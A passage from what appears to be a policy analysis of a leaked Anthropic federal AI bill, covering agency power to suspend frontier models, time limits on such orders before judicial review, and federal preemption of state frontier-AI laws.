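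Civil-liberties groups have good reason to distrust an order that takes effect before anyone reviews it. EFF argues that the administration has repeatedly singled out one company for arbitrary sanctions, and stresses that a preliminary injunction stopped the Pentagon's. Citing the Fable letter, the Cato Institute similarly argues that officials have great influence over AI and few effective constraints, and it wants Congress to set a framework. The right to sue may offer little protection, since Anthropic chose to negotiate in response to the letter. Requiring the government to seek review before an order takes effect protects companies that are afraid to sue.

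Waiting for a judge is less of a problem than critics of the leaked bill suggest when the government has its evidence ready. The states that sued over gun files got a restraining order within a day, and judges decided the contested requests in the AI cases within 47 days. A delay of a day or two may be tolerable for a hosted model but too long for weights about to go online. A compromise would let an agency suspend a model at once but have the order lapse after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended it. Federal courts put the same limit on their own restraining orders issued without notice, and it would have forced the government to explain the Fable letter before the letter was lifted on the eighteenth day.

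Anthropic's draft might not have prevented that letter. Stanciuc reports that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino says it leaves export controls and other national-security powers in place. If Cimino is right, Commerce could bypass the judge by sending the developer another letter, and the draft's protection against abuse would fail in the case that seems to have inspired it.

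### Federal laws that would displace the states'

The leaked bill would also override the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would do the same. Safety advocates generally prefer it because, unlike Anthropic's bill, it sets standards for evaluators. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would have stopped states from regulating model development for three years. Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposal would override conflicting state laws except those that protect minors better, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

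Anthropic's draft goes further in one respect. Hashim reports that it would stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That would probably end Florida's request for a court order against OpenAI's new models. Calvin concludes that the bill would make it harder to get a court to restrict a frontier model, and he seems right about state courts.

The argument for one federal standard is that companies would face a single set of duties and lawsuits. Cimino says Anthropic wants only narrow preemption in return for national rules that are stronger overall, and the company has promised to rewrite wording that he admitted was "not precise enough". The 26 attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September oppose any preemption and want the power to enforce the federal rules themselves (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on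 Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework*, 2026). Capitol News Illinois reported that Governor Pritzker blamed Congress for failing to pass something similar when he signed SB 315.

The states have partly prepared for a federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits. These clauses make it harder to argue that the state laws obstruct federal policy.

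Hashim also objects that Anthropic's bill never lets Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen it. That is a serious flaw when models change every few months, but it would also make the law harder to block. Duties written into the statute leave courts no agency regulation to suspend and no dispute about whether the agency exceeded its powers, which is how both sets of FCC rules failed in court. Congress would have to choose between this protection and letting an agency update the rules.

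Preemption also makes any early order more consequential. If a judge suspends New York's act, California's still applies. If a federal law had replaced all three state acts and a judge suspended its main duties, the clause displacing the state acts might remain in force, particularly if the law had a severability clause. Neither the state acts nor the main federal duties would then bind developers until the appeals ended. Congress could prevent this by providing that state laws give way only while the federal duties are enforceable.
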